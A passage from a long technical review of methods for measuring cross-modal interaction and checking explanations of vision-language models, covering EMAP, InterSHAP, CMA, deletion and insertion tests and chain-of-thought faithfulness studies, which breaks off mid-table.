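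GridVQA-X usually calls the bag-of-words rule a cross-modal shortcut, but once calls it unimodal. "Cross-modal" is correct, because no sum of an image score and a text score can reproduce the answers.

Belsare and colleagues also explain the supposed error incorrectly. They say that masking either modality damages the shortcut, and that EMAP wrongly counts this dependence on both inputs as deep synergy. EMAP doesn't mask anything, and dependence on both inputs is not enough to produce a high score. A purely additive model also gets worse when it loses either input, but its projection is identical to the model, so EMAP would measure no interaction.

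EMAP describes how a model's outputs vary over the inputs it receives, not whether the same rule would give right answers on other data. The shortcut model's failure on the pure dataset is therefore not evidence against its score on the shortcut dataset either.

### Why the score need not rise with depth

Neither definition ties the score to the number of relations, because both methods treat the image as one unit and the question as another. When the pure model checks that a red square is left of a circle, it compares two parts of the same image. If the question is fixed, the model is a function of the image alone, however many relations it checks. Cross-modal interaction measures how much the question changes the effect of the image, and a third anchor may or may not increase that change.

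For example, both images could also contain a blue circle and a green triangle, with every square to the left of the circle. The question "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" and its yellow counterpart then have the same answers as before, so EMAP misses 82% of the variation. Adding "and above the green triangle" to both questions makes the answers depend on which squares are below the triangle.

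| Questions | Image A: red, yellow | Image B: red, yellow | Variation the additive model misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relation | 2, 1 | 1, 3 | 82% |
| Two relations; one red square in A and one yellow square in B are below the triangle | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 33% |
| Two relations; only one yellow square in B is below the triangle | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 100% |

The model checks every relation perfectly in all three rows. The score can rise or fall because it depends on the pattern of answers.

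InterSHAP also has little room for the required rise, because it is a share that cannot exceed 1 and was already 0.921 at depth 1. Exclusive-or involves a single comparison and scores nearly 1, so high scores are not limited to questions with several relations.

The answers in GridVQA-X change with depth. Deeper questions tend to have lower counts as answers, and "1" is the answer to 37.2% of sparse mixed counting questions at depth 3. An additive model can do better when answers are more predictable. If EMAP's fraction is the share of correct answers lost, and the projected model does at least as well as one that always answers "1", the fraction cannot exceed 0.628 on these questions. The reported fraction is slightly higher, at 0.673, which is possible if it includes dense scenes or was calculated with another formula.

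PID would have had a similar problem. Synergy can't exceed the uncertainty of the answer, which is 2 bits for four equally likely counts but 1.75 bits if their probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. PID could therefore show less synergy at greater depth even if the model always combined image and text the same way.

Wenderoth and colleagues found two patterns that fit this account. When they extended an exclusive-or task from two modalities to four, the InterSHAP score fell from 98% to 64%. They attributed this mainly to partial information revealing more of the answers and to less accurate networks. In a network that identifies blood-cell types from RNA and protein data, interaction mattered most for the rarest type, which made up 97 of the 7,132 cells. The two inputs together raised that type's average probability by 0.52, and interaction accounted for 0.45 of the increase. Interaction contributed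 almost nothing for the two most common types. Predicting a common answer may depend less on combining the inputs, although rare cells might also be harder to recognise for biological reasons.

This does not prove that the shift in answers caused the fall in GridVQA-X. The 37.2% covers only one group of questions, and a real defect could have contributed. Like DIME, EMAP includes the model's arbitrary outputs for questions whose anchors are missing from the scene, and such questions are probably more common at depth 3 than at depth 1. Belsare and colleagues could be right that EMAP becomes less reliable on deeper questions, but for a reason that their check does not isolate.

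### What an auditor learns from the number

Belsare and colleagues' case is stronger than the check shows. Someone auditing a model wants to know whether it checks the relation or only matches words to objects, and the scores can be identical in the two cases. Suppose the images for the depth-1 questions each had one more red square and one more yellow square, both to the right of the circle. The relation-checking model still answers 2 and 1 for image A and 1 and 3 for image B. The counting model now answers 3 and 2 for image A and 2 and 4 for image B. It gets every question wrong, but adding one to every output changes neither the variation nor the interaction, so EMAP's share is 82% for both models. InterSHAP can't distinguish them either.

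Hessel and Lee ask in their list of questions whether EMAP reveals what type of reasoning a task requires, and answer that on real datasets it does so no more than comparing models does.

Researchers nevertheless treat a higher score as a sign of better integration. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that its training objective raised InterSHAP from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour-detection dataset, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on medical records. It calls this strong evidence of "richer cross-modal complementary interactions". The increases are evidence of more interaction if they exceed the noise, but learning a new word-matching shortcut could produce the same increases.

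*MSCR* also measures how often the combined model is right when single-modality predictors are wrong. This shows that the interaction is useful on the test data, which InterSHAP alone does not show. It wouldn't expose the shortcut either, because the counting model correctly answers many questions in the shortcut dataset that neither the image nor the text could answer alone.

### A control that would decide

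The easiest way to check the fall with depth is to compute the scores without a network. Hessel and Lee applied EMAP directly to randomly generated logical formulas. GridVQA-X has an exact rule for every question, so researchers could compute both scores for a short program that counts the true targets and for another that counts all matching objects. If the first program's score also fell between depths 1 and 3, the fall would come from the questions rather than from the pure model or the estimators.

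The next step is to equalise the answers. Matching the overall distribution at each depth would help, but it isn't sufficient. With two images and two questions, the answers could be 1, 1 for the first image and 2, 2 for the second, or they could be 1, 2 and 2, 1. Both sets have the same distribution, but the image alone determines the answer in the first, so there is no interaction, while all the variation in the second comes from the interaction between image and question.

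A better design would pair every scene with every question, and every scene would contain every anchor mentioned in the questions. At each depth, every scene would have the same mix of answers across the questions, and every question would have the same mix across the scenes. Neither input alone would then help predict the answer, so the additive projection would be constant. The right interaction score for a model that answers correctly would be 100% at depths 1, 2 and 3, whether researchers used EMAP's share of missed variation or InterSHAP with averages as stand-ins.

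Running the pure model on this set would distinguish between the explanations for the reported fall in scores. If its scores stayed near 100%, uneven answers or missing anchors had caused the fall. If its scores still fell with depth while its answers remained correct, the scores had been computed wrongly, and the complaint against them would be better supported. A correct score would not rise with depth in either case, so even a perfect estimator would fail the additive fallacy check.

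## Classifiers trained to rely on the image, the text or both

EMAP and InterSHAP treat the image as one block and the text as another, so a fairer test would use models whose reliance on each block is known. Hasić and colleagues trained classifiers that need only the image, only the text, or both, and used them to compare their own method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), with seven others.

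### One set of inputs, three sets of labels

Each input pairs a coloured handwritten digit from the MNIST collection with a short text record containing a number. The digit and the number are independent, and all 100 combinations are equally common. One classifier is trained to predict the digit, another the number, and a third both. All three pass the input through Gemma-3-4B, a pretrained model that accepts images and text, and feed its final internal vector to a small trained network. Their test accuracies are 95.4% for the digit, 100% for the number and 95.0% for both.

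Because the record contains no information about the digit, a classifier that used only the record would name the digit correctly about 10% of the time. The digit classifier must therefore use the image, and by the same argument the number classifier must use the text. The other input may still have some effect. In BAM, which also varied only the labels, the irrelevant objects slightly affected the scene network's accuracy.

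The paper is unclear about what the text contains, describing it both as a list that assigns codes to colours and as a record containing the number. If the number classifier had to look up the number by the digit's colour, it would need the image too. The best-performing explainers give the image only 2% to 5% of the credit, which suggests that the classifier reads the number directly from the text.

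### Changing the labels or changing the images

Belsare and colleagues change the training scenes and keep the rule for the correct answer the same. Hasić and colleagues train their classifiers on the same inputs but with different labels.

| | Changed labels | Changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Digit and number classifiers | GridVQA-X's pure and shortcut models |
| Correct answer to the same input | Depends on the classifier | Same for both models |
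| Evidence of what a model uses | High accuracy on a label that only one modality reveals | Errors on scenes where the shortcut fails |
| Difference an explainer should detect | Which modality decides | Which rule the model follows |

Changing the labels gives more direct evidence, because no second rule based on the record could predict the digit. But neither classifier takes a shortcut, since the image is the right evidence for the digit and the text is the right evidence for the number. Finding a model that gives correct answers for the wrong reason is harder, and GridVQA-X comes closer to that problem.

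The label design also changes the output to be explained. For an image of a 7 with the number 3 in the text, the classifier that relies on the image answers 7 and the one that relies on the text answers 3. If the numbers in the text run from 0 to 9, researchers could remove this difference by testing only inputs whose digit and number match. Both classifiers would then give the same answer from different evidence.

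Another approach selects questions instead of training models. *MoGround* (2026), which studies modality distraction in vision-language models, has a model answer each multiple-choice question with the image, with a caption, and with both. It drops the question if the three responses don't fit the pattern expected when one modality determines the answer. The results apply to the model used for filtering, and another model may answer the same question from different evidence.

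### How CMA divides the credit

CMA searches for a similar input that the classifier answers differently, then restores the original image and the original text one at a time. Diffusion models, which generate data by reversing a gradual corruption, produce candidate edits. The image model creates a variant by adding noise to all or part of the picture and then removing it. The text model replaces lines or sentences with others from the training data. The search favours edits that make the original answer less likely, and uses only the classifier's scores, not its gradients.

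CMA accepts an edited input if the answer changes and the new answer stays the same through several more rounds of adding and removing image noise. It then measures the log-odds of the original answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that answer's probability.

In one of Hasić and colleagues' examples, a planted corner marker makes a classifier label a 7 as a 0. Removing the marker restores the answer 7, while editing only the text leaves the answer at 0. Editing both gives 8. The log-odds below are invented to fit those answers.

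| Image | Text | Answer | Log-odds of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 | 4 |
| Original | Edited | 0 | 3.5 |
| Edited | Original | 7 | −2 |
| Edited | Edited | 8 | −3 |

- Image: 3.5 − (−3) = 6.5
- Text: −2 − (−3) = 1
- Interaction: 4 − 3.5 − (−2) + (−3) = −0.5

The three terms add up to 7, the full difference between the original and the edited input. In absolute value, the image term makes up about 81% of the total, the text term 13% and the interaction term 6%. When CMA keeps several edited inputs, it first averages the scores over them.

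Edited inputs should be more natural inputs for a classifier than blank images or missing text, but the shares depend on which edits the search finds. CMA uses classifier scores to propose and select text edits, but only to select image edits. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that this difference can affect the result. An edited image may also contradict the original text.

### Which modality each explainer named

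For each classifier, Hasić and colleagues ran the explainers on 100 inputs and counted how often the right modality received the most credit. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by altering inputs. MM-SHAP adds up the Shapley values within each modality, over words for the text and regions for the image. Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient, and EAGLE searches for image regions that are sufficient and necessary for the output.

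| Explainer | Image share: digit classifier | Image share: number classifier | Correct modality: digit classifier | Correct modality: number classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 83.9% | 77.3% | 94.3% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 51.6% | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 35.4% | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| EAGLE | 55.9% | 30.7% | 67.7% | 93.7% |
| MultiViz | 51.7% | 26.5% | 57.3% | 100% |
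| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 2.0% | 100% | 100% |
| CMA | 87.7% | 4.8% | 100% | 100% |

Testing both classifiers matters because Input×Gradient looks excellent on the digit classifier but also favours the image when the text determines the output. MM-SHAP has the opposite bias.

Yet every explainer's average image share is lower for the number classifier, as it should be. MultiViz's share falls by about half, even though it identifies the right modality for only 57.3% of the digit classifier's inputs. An explainer can therefore detect a difference between two models while attributing too much to the same modality in both. Finding the deciding modality is easier than finding the spatial shortcut, so this result is consistent with Belsare and colleagues' finding that MultiViz missed the shortcut. But it makes it less likely that MultiViz is insensitive to the model in general.

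SHAPE, which measures contributions to accuracy over a whole dataset, attributes 87.8% of the digit classifier's performance to interaction, even though the text contains no information about the digit. This may be because removing the text produces an unfamiliar input on which the classifier makes mistakes. SHAPE would then count the text as necessary, although its content doesn't matter.

CMA's developers designed the test on which it scored perfectly, and InterSHAP also got a perfect score. Because the two methods calculate the same three terms, their agreement is weak evidence that the exact shares are right. The test checks only the largest share. It also leaves out the pair classifier, so it doesn't check a large interaction term.

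### Using both inputs without combining them

The pair classifier would not provide that check by itself, because it can use both inputs without the image and text interacting in its logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Suppose the image adds 5 to the logit of every pair with the right digit, and the text adds 5 to every pair with the right number. The correct pair then has a logit of 10, half-correct pairs have 5, and the rest have 0. The classifier always picks the correct pair, even though each logit is just the sum of an image term and a text term.

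An additive model can't do the same for exclusive-or. Let L(i, t) be the logit for answer 1 minus the logit for answer 0 when the image bit is i and the text bit is t. A correct model needs L(0,1) and L(1,0) to be positive, and L(0,0) and L(1,1) to be negative. But if L is an image score plus a text score, then

L(0,1) + L(1,0) = L(0,0) + L(1,1)

because each side contains the same four scores. The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible.

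Even for the additive pair classifier, the reported interaction depends on the output scale. In the following calculation, the edits replace the digit and the number with different ones, and the scores are for the original pair.

| Output scale | Both original | Only one original | Both edited | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Log-odds, as in CMA | 2.08 | −5.11 | −10.12 | 18% |
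| Probability, as in InterSHAP | 0.889 | 0.006 | 0.00004 | 99% |

With averages as stand-ins, which is closer to normal practice for InterSHAP, the share is still 81% on the probability scale. On the log-odds scale, it approaches one third as the classifier becomes more confident, because log-odds compare the pair with all 99 alternatives together, and the combined score of those alternatives is not a sum of an image part and a text part. With two classes there is only one alternative, so additive logits produce additive log-odds.

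Equal shares of credit also don't show whether a model combines its inputs. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) reports that about 55% of the credit goes to text and 45% to images when models such as BLIP, LLaVA and PaliGemma answer questions about photographs. It interprets this as balanced integration, but a purely additive model could produce the same shares.

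### Planted shortcuts

Hasić and colleagues also trained other classifiers on data with planted shortcuts, for a test closer to an audit. One classifier names digits. In one setting, a 3×3 marker in the corner of the image indicates a 0 in 2% of inputs. In another setting, a line beginning "Site:" reveals the correct class in 2% of inputs. A second classifier uses the image and the report to label chest X-ray studies from the OpenI collection as normal or abnormal. A hospital marker on the image indicates "abnormal" in 6% of the 2,182 studies.

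When the rest of the input supported a different answer, the classifiers still followed the shortcut 83% of the time for the corner marker, 77% for the "Site:" line and 97% for the hospital marker. The researchers tested the explainers only on cases where the classifier had followed the shortcut. In these cases, the prediction agrees with the planted cue and conflicts with the rest of the input, so the right explanation is much more certain than high accuracy would make it.

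CMA flags an input when its three signed terms are unusually far from those of a reference group, measured by the distance to the 25th nearest reference input. Each group contains 200 MNIST inputs or 100 X-ray studies, including four examples of each shortcut, which are too few to make one another look normal. The table shows the average shares and how many inputs CMA flags at a 10% review threshold.

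| Data | Shortcut followed | Image | Text | Interaction | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 39.6% | 41.2% | 19.2% | 0% |
| MNIST | Corner marker | 74.9% | 15.2% | 10.0% | 100% |
| MNIST | "Site:" line | 8.0% | 72.9% | 19.1% | 73.8% |
| X-rays | None | 18.8% | 71.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| X-rays | Hospital marker | 77.7% | 15.7% | 6.6% | 100% |

At a 20% threshold, CMA flags 81.0% of the "Site:" cases, but also 4.4% of the ordinary MNIST inputs and 6.7% of the ordinary X-ray studies.

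AUROC summarises detection over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random shortcut case looks more unusual than a random ordinary input, so guessing gives 0.5. CMA scores 0.987 on MNIST and 1.000 on X-rays, and InterSHAP scores 0.985 and 1.000. EAGLE scores 0.808 and 0.995. The other explainers score between 0.438 and 0.774 on MNIST and between 0.360 and 0.675 on X-rays.

The evaluation started with only 15 inputs per MNIST group and 10 per X-ray group, and the researchers then removed cases where the classifier hadn't followed the shortcut. The difference between CMA and InterSHAP is too small to matter, and a perfect score on these X-rays doesn't imply near-perfect detection in a hospital.

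CMA has a clearer advantage in locating the shortcut. The IoU between its edited image region and the planted marker is 0.97 on MNIST and 0.84 on X-rays. MultiViz has the next-best scores, 0.56 and 0.15, and InterSHAP doesn't locate anything within a modality. On the "Site:" line, CMA and EAGLE both score 1.00. CMA tries edits within local windows, which suits small, compact markers, but a shortcut spread across the whole background could be harder to isolate.

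Detection also depends on the shortcut being rare and changing the usual balance between modalities. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may look typical. The hospital marker is easier to detect because it makes the classifier rely on the image instead of the report, which it usually relies on. A misleading phrase in the report might leave each modality's share almost unchanged. GridVQA-X's shortcut model would be even harder to detect, since its shortcut works on every training question and uses both modalities.

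Two further experiments show that CMA responds to changes in its inputs, but neither has a known correct explanation to compare against. In one, the researchers gradually replaced the image with background or hid the text, and credit moved to the intact modality. This has to happen at full corruption, because the original and edited versions of the corrupted modality are then identical. In the other, they gave 47 dermatology cases to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model. The text's average share rose from 29.8% for the shortest descriptions to 52.7% for the longest. Longer descriptions probably contain more evidence, but the correct shares are unknown.

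CMA takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, so Hasić and colleagues recommend it for offline audits. On X-ray studies, 98.5% of the edits changed the answer, but the researchers caution that an edited report and image may not make medical sense.

### From exclusive-or to spatial questions

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on synthetic datasets of 20,000 samples, using vectors of about 100 numbers as modalities. An exclusive-or rule determined the labels, except in one dataset with no meaningful information. The researchers varied which vectors held the necessary information and trained small networks on the resulting datasets. The scores for two modalities were as follows:

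| Information about the label | Network's F1 score | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| All in one vector | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| Available only from both together | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| The same in both vectors | 97.4% | 38.6% |
| None | 50.0% | 57.8% |

Networks that received only one vector from the second dataset did no better than chance, which confirms that the task requires both vectors. Wenderoth and colleagues also trained a network that keeps the vectors separate until its output layer. It failed to learn the exclusive-or rule, with an F1 score of 49.7%, and its InterSHAP score was 0.5%. This is good evidence that InterSHAP measures what a network has learned rather than what the task requires.

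A network can get a high InterSHAP score without having learned anything useful. In the row for data without information, InterSHAP attributed more than half of such a network's behaviour to interaction. Wenderoth and colleagues present this result as evidence that the score doesn't depend on performance.

The main tests also check little of the range between zero and almost total interaction, and a method that separates those two extremes may still be inaccurate between them. On a second kind of artificial data, InterSHAP gave 2.3% and 2.6% when one vector held the information, 7.1% and 9.7% in mixed cases, and 10.5% when the task needed both vectors. The researchers expected this order, but they had no independent value for how much interaction each network should have.

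In the exclusive-or test, detecting interaction between modalities is enough to tell a correct network from an additive one, because only the correct network has any. For spatial questions, even perfect detection would not distinguish the relation-checking model from the counting model, because both have such interaction.

Suppose a scene has three red squares and one green square, all left of a blue circle, and the question asks how many red squares are left of the circle. One edit turns a red square green, and another changes "red" to "green" in the question. Both models give the same count in all four cases.

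| Scene | Question about | Relation-checking model | Counting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Red squares | 3 | 3 |
| Original | Green squares | 1 | 1 |
| Edited | Red squares | 2 | 2 |
| Edited | Green squares | 2 | 2 |

If we use the count as the output, both models have an image term of −1, a text term of 0 and an interaction term of 2. Any method that calculates its shares from these four outputs will give both models the same explanation, however accurate the calculation.

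A different edit, moving one red square to the right of the circle, would distinguish the two models. The relation-checking model's answer to the original question would fall to 2, while the counting model would still answer 3. CMA's edits could therefore reveal that the counting model ignores the relation, even where CMA's modality shares could not. GridVQA-X's generator could produce these edits exactly, without a diffusion model, and researchers could check whether CMA finds them for the pure model and correctly rejects them for the shortcut model.

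## Testing large vision-language models whose pathway is unknown

Researchers can edit scenes for any model that accepts a picture and a question, but to judge an explainer they also need to know which rule the model follows. Belsare and colleagues ran explainers only on the two small models they had trained. They tested four existing open models only for accuracy. The table gives results for sparse scenes from the pure dataset, with the shortcut model for comparison.

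| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Gemma-3-4B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-30B | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-only counting | 68 | 48 | 16 | 70 | 100 |
| Mixed counting, depth 1 | 32 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| Mixed counting, depth 2 | 28 | 30 | 28 | 28 | 8 |
| Mixed counting, depth 3 | 32 | 38 | 40 | 34 | 14 |

Qwen3-VL-30B, the largest of the four models, scores 70% on plain counting and 20% when the question adds one spatial relation. It may ignore the relation or misjudge the positions. Three of the four models do better at greater depth, probably because more of the answers are 1. LLaVA, the worst of the four at plain counting, has the highest score at depth 3, close to what it would get by always answering 1. These figures don't cover current frontier models.

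### Deletion and insertion

When a large model's rule is unknown, researchers usually test a heatmap by hiding the parts of the image it ranks highest and measuring how the output changes. In a deletion test, they remove image patches in order of attribution, highest first, and record the model's confidence in its original answer after each step. The score is the area under the confidence curve, and a lower score is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the patches in the same order, so a higher score is better.

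Suppose a photograph is divided into four patches and a model is 90% confident that the photograph contains a tennis racket. Its confidence falls to 10% when the patch showing the racket is removed.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap ranks the racket first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Heatmap ranks the racket last | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |

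The test needs no mask and no human judgement of the right evidence, which is what Jacovi and Goldberg asked for. However, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, prove that it breaks down when image and text are redundant. Let f be the model's confidence, I the image, T the text, and I_k the share k of patches that the explainer ranks highest. The deletion score is

∫₀¹ f(I \ I_k, T) dk

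If the model is fully confident and can answer from either input alone, f stays at 1 however many patches are missing. Every explainer, whether perfect or random, then gets a deletion score of 1, the worst possible, and an insertion score of 1, the best possible, so neither score can rank explainers on such an input.

Ky and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" and a box that a person drew around the racket. Deleting the box's contents hardly changes the model's confidence. They treat the box as the perfect explanation, but if the model guesses "yes" from the wording, a heatmap of the racket is wrong and its bad score is correct. Hiding the text would help show whether the model relies on the wording or can answer from either the image or the text, because it would stay confident only in the second case.

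The researchers also found that how deletion and insertion ranked explainers depended on whether patches or words were hidden. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They call this an evaluation collapse, but an explainer can be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words, so the two rankings don't have to agree.

### Synergistic Faithfulness

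Ky and colleagues' alternative hides the highest-ranked patches and words both separately and together. If T_k is the share k of words that the explainer ranks highest, and ∅ marks a fully hidden image or text, they compute

D(k) = f(I \ I_k, T \ T_k) − f(I \ I_k, T) − f(I, T \ T_k) + f(I, T)

R(k) = f(I_k, T_k) − f(I_k, ∅) − f(∅, T_k) + f(∅, ∅)

Synergistic Faithfulness = ½ (∫₀¹ D(k) dk + ∫₀¹ R(k) dk)

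D and R are each an interaction term for two players, the top patches and the top words. D is computed by removing them from the full input, and R by adding them to an empty one.

The formula doesn't solve the redundancy problem. Suppose only one patch and one word matter, out of many. The table shows approximate scores for an explainer that ranks both first and for one that ranks both last.

| The model answers correctly if it has | Both ranked first | Both ranked last |
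|---|---|---|
| The patch and the word | 1 | 0 |
| The patch or the word | −1 | 0 |

In the second row, the inputs are redundant and the correct explanation gets the lower score. Synergistic Faithfulness is therefore a reasonable measure only when the evidence works in combination. Ky and colleagues try to ensure this by using three datasets designed to prevent text-only answers, but they acknowledge that models can still rely on text biases in one of them, RePOPE.

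They checked the score against the exact Shapley interaction index on 200 inputs. To make the exact calculation possible, they grouped the parts into eight players: the top patches, the top words, and six mixtures of the remaining parts. The rank correlation was 0.92, and the average time fell from 281 seconds to 11, which they report as a 24-fold speed-up.

This is good evidence that the approximation works, but the two quantities overlap by design. The exact index averages the interaction over all 64 combinations of the six background players. Synergistic Faithfulness uses only the two combinations in which all the players are absent or all are present, and these carry two sevenths of the weight in the exact index. The correlation was 0.90 even for random attributions, so it is evidence that the calculations agree but doesn't show that a high score identifies a correct explanation.

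Ky and colleagues then scored eight explainers on three open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The last column shows the gain over random attributions, statistically adjusted for the model, dataset and input.

| Explainer | Average score | Adjusted gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.029 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| Gradient × Rollout | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.090 | 0.017 |
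| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0 |

The top three methods follow information through a transformer's attention layers. LLaVA-CAM and TAM are newer and specific to vision-language models, but they barely beat random attributions. Ky and colleagues suspect that these two methods work like object detectors, marking whatever stands out.

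Scores differ much less between explainers than between models. On RePOPE, AttnLRP scores 0.178 for InternVL and 0.032 for LLaVA, while random attributions score 0.126 and 0.022. The top explainer also varies by dataset. Gradient × Rollout has the largest gain on two datasets, but less than half of AttnLRP's gain on RePOPE. The settings may also have affected the results, since Ky and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with only five steps and left out a rule that AttnLRP's developers recommend for image layers.

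The benchmark treats the model's response to masking as the ground truth. Ky and colleagues replace hidden patches with heavily blurred ones and hidden words with padding symbols, and a different choice of replacements could change the scores. The benchmark also has no planted pathway to compare explanations with. Matching words to objects is itself an interaction, so an explainer could score well on a counting model without revealing that the model ignores "left of".

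*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses deletion and insertion to evaluate VTRACE, a method that traces credit from the input through the words of a model's written reasoning. In one example, the patch showing a police officer's cap ranks 164th of 176 when only direct contributions count, 51st along the strongest single path, and 2nd when VTRACE adds up all the paths. Across six benchmarks, VTRACE improved average insertion scores by 6.8% and deletion scores by 9.3% when the researchers hid only patches, and by 7.1% and 18.0% when they hid both patches and words.

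Hiding both avoids the flat curve, because the remaining input can no longer make up for what is missing. But it doesn't separate interaction from two independent effects, so an explainer could get a good joint score on a purely additive model. VTRACE also sets the balance between image and text by masking each, which is close to what the joint test measures, but this adjustment accounts for little of its success. Without it, the joint deletion score rises only from 0.187 to 0.200.

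### Editing the evidence in chest X-rays

Masking shows how a model reacts to damaged inputs. An image editor can instead replace the evidence with something realistic. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, use one to select cases where the region that experts marked does affect the model's answer. Each question asks whether the X-ray shows a particular finding, and each case has to pass three checks:

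1. The model answers the original question correctly.
2. The answer flips when the editor removes the finding from the marked region.
3. The answer stays the same when the editor changes the area outside that region.

The researchers applied the checks separately to six open models and kept 3,940 cases, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with step-by-step reasoning. They tested 11 existing explainers and their own method, MedFocus, which covers one anatomical region at a time and measures how much this lowers the probability of the original output. The table shows the average IoU with the marked region on the direct-answer cases for MedFocus and three of the strongest existing methods.

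| IoU (%) | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Prompting the model, then refining its box | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention has the best IoU of the existing methods on two of the three datasets, but mostly because its boxes are very large. They contain nearly all of the marked region on every dataset, yet on VinDr-CXR less than 8% of their area lies inside that region. Xiong and colleagues turn every heatmap into boxes before scoring it, so a few stray pixels can make the boxes larger.

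A low IoU could also mean that a model uses only part of the marked region. Precision, the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the region, is less affected by this. Occlusion, which hides one patch at a time, has a precision of 60% on ImaGenome but only 22% on VinDr-CXR. Because edits outside the region didn't change the answers, its low precision there is better evidence than a low IoU that occlusion marked the wrong places. Occlusion still has higher precision than MedFocus on VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR. MedFocus has its largest lead in IoU on ImaGenome, the dataset that supplied its list of anatomical regions.

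The three checks provide much better evidence about the model than the experts' boxes alone. They do not show which features inside the region the model uses, or that it needs nothing outside the region, since a different background edit might have changed the answer. They also exclude cases where the model reaches the right answer by a shortcut outside the region, which is like running explainers only on the pure model in GridVQA-X. An explainer that always marked the diseased area would therefore do very well, whatever the model used. Hasić and colleagues tested for that failure by planting a hospital marker, but they had to train the classifier themselves.

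### What a written explanation mentions

Large models can also explain themselves in words, and many write a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) before the answer. Belsare and colleagues leave evaluating such explanations to future work.

One approach is to remove an object from the picture and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this with eight open models and two sets of photographs. Automatic filtering kept 5,307 of the 14,000 candidate pairs of original and edited images.

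The simplest score counts a failure only when removing an object changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention that object. If removing an object changes 4% of the answers, a model that never mentions any of these objects still scores 96%. The study found that scores of this kind were often close to the maximum. Its alternative score is the correlation between how far the answer probabilities shift and whether the explanation mentions the object, so a model can't get a high score by mentioning everything. The shift is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the answer probabilities. If three options go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is ½ (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3.

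By this measure, chains of thought were unreliable. They sometimes left out an object whose removal had shifted the prediction substantially, and mentioned objects whose removal had little effect. Explanations that the models wrote after answering matched the shifts better, possibly because when the explanation comes first, any difference in its wording can change the answer, including differences unrelated to the object.

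To check that the shifts did not come merely from editing, the researchers passed images through the editor without removing anything, which caused smaller shifts. In a manual check of 141 examples, the edit and its description were correct in 88%, and the automatic detection of mentions was correct in 92%.

On the grid, this method could detect when a counting model's explanation wrongly includes the blue circle, because removing the circle wouldn't change the model's answer. It would be less useful for the red squares, since both models' explanations may include them and removing a target changes both counts.

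*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) instead edits the visual features that the model's explanation cites, and a judge model scores the new answer and explanation. The top score of 5 requires both to fit the edited image. However, a model that used different evidence could also answer correctly on both images, so a high score is only weak evidence that the model used the cited features.

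Another test is to insert a cue and check whether the explanation acknowledges it. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, altered the text or image in chest X-ray questions and evaluated the explanations of six models. Proprietary models scored 25.0% on causal attribution, which covers whether explanations acknowledge inserted cues, and open models scored 1.4%. Some open models still matched the proprietary ones in accuracy, and the gap in clinical fidelity was much smaller (36.1% versus 31.7%). Cues in the text changed explanations more than cues in the image.

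Four readers helped check these scores. Agreement with radiologists was strong for attribution (a rank correlation of 0.670) and moderate for fidelity (0.387), so the attribution gap is the more convincing result. Because the researchers insert the cue, they can measure its effect by comparing answers with and without it, but they do not learn how the model reaches its answer when there is no cue. Moll and colleagues also found that a model can acknowledge a cue and still fail to base its explanation on the X-ray.

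### Whether the answer follows the image or the text

A chain of thought can influence the answer as well as describe it. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, measures this influence on spatial questions such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Each image has a twin with the opposite depth order. Zhang lets a model write its reasoning about the original image, deletes the concluding sentence, and asks for the answer with the remaining text held fixed. The model sees this text once with the original image and once with its twin. The image effect is

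P(a | original) − P(a | twin)

where a is the correct answer for the original. It is 100 points if the answer always follows the image and 0 if the image makes no difference. The table shows results for seven open models, including two further tests on natural images.

| Images | Image effect, direct answer | Image effect, fixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
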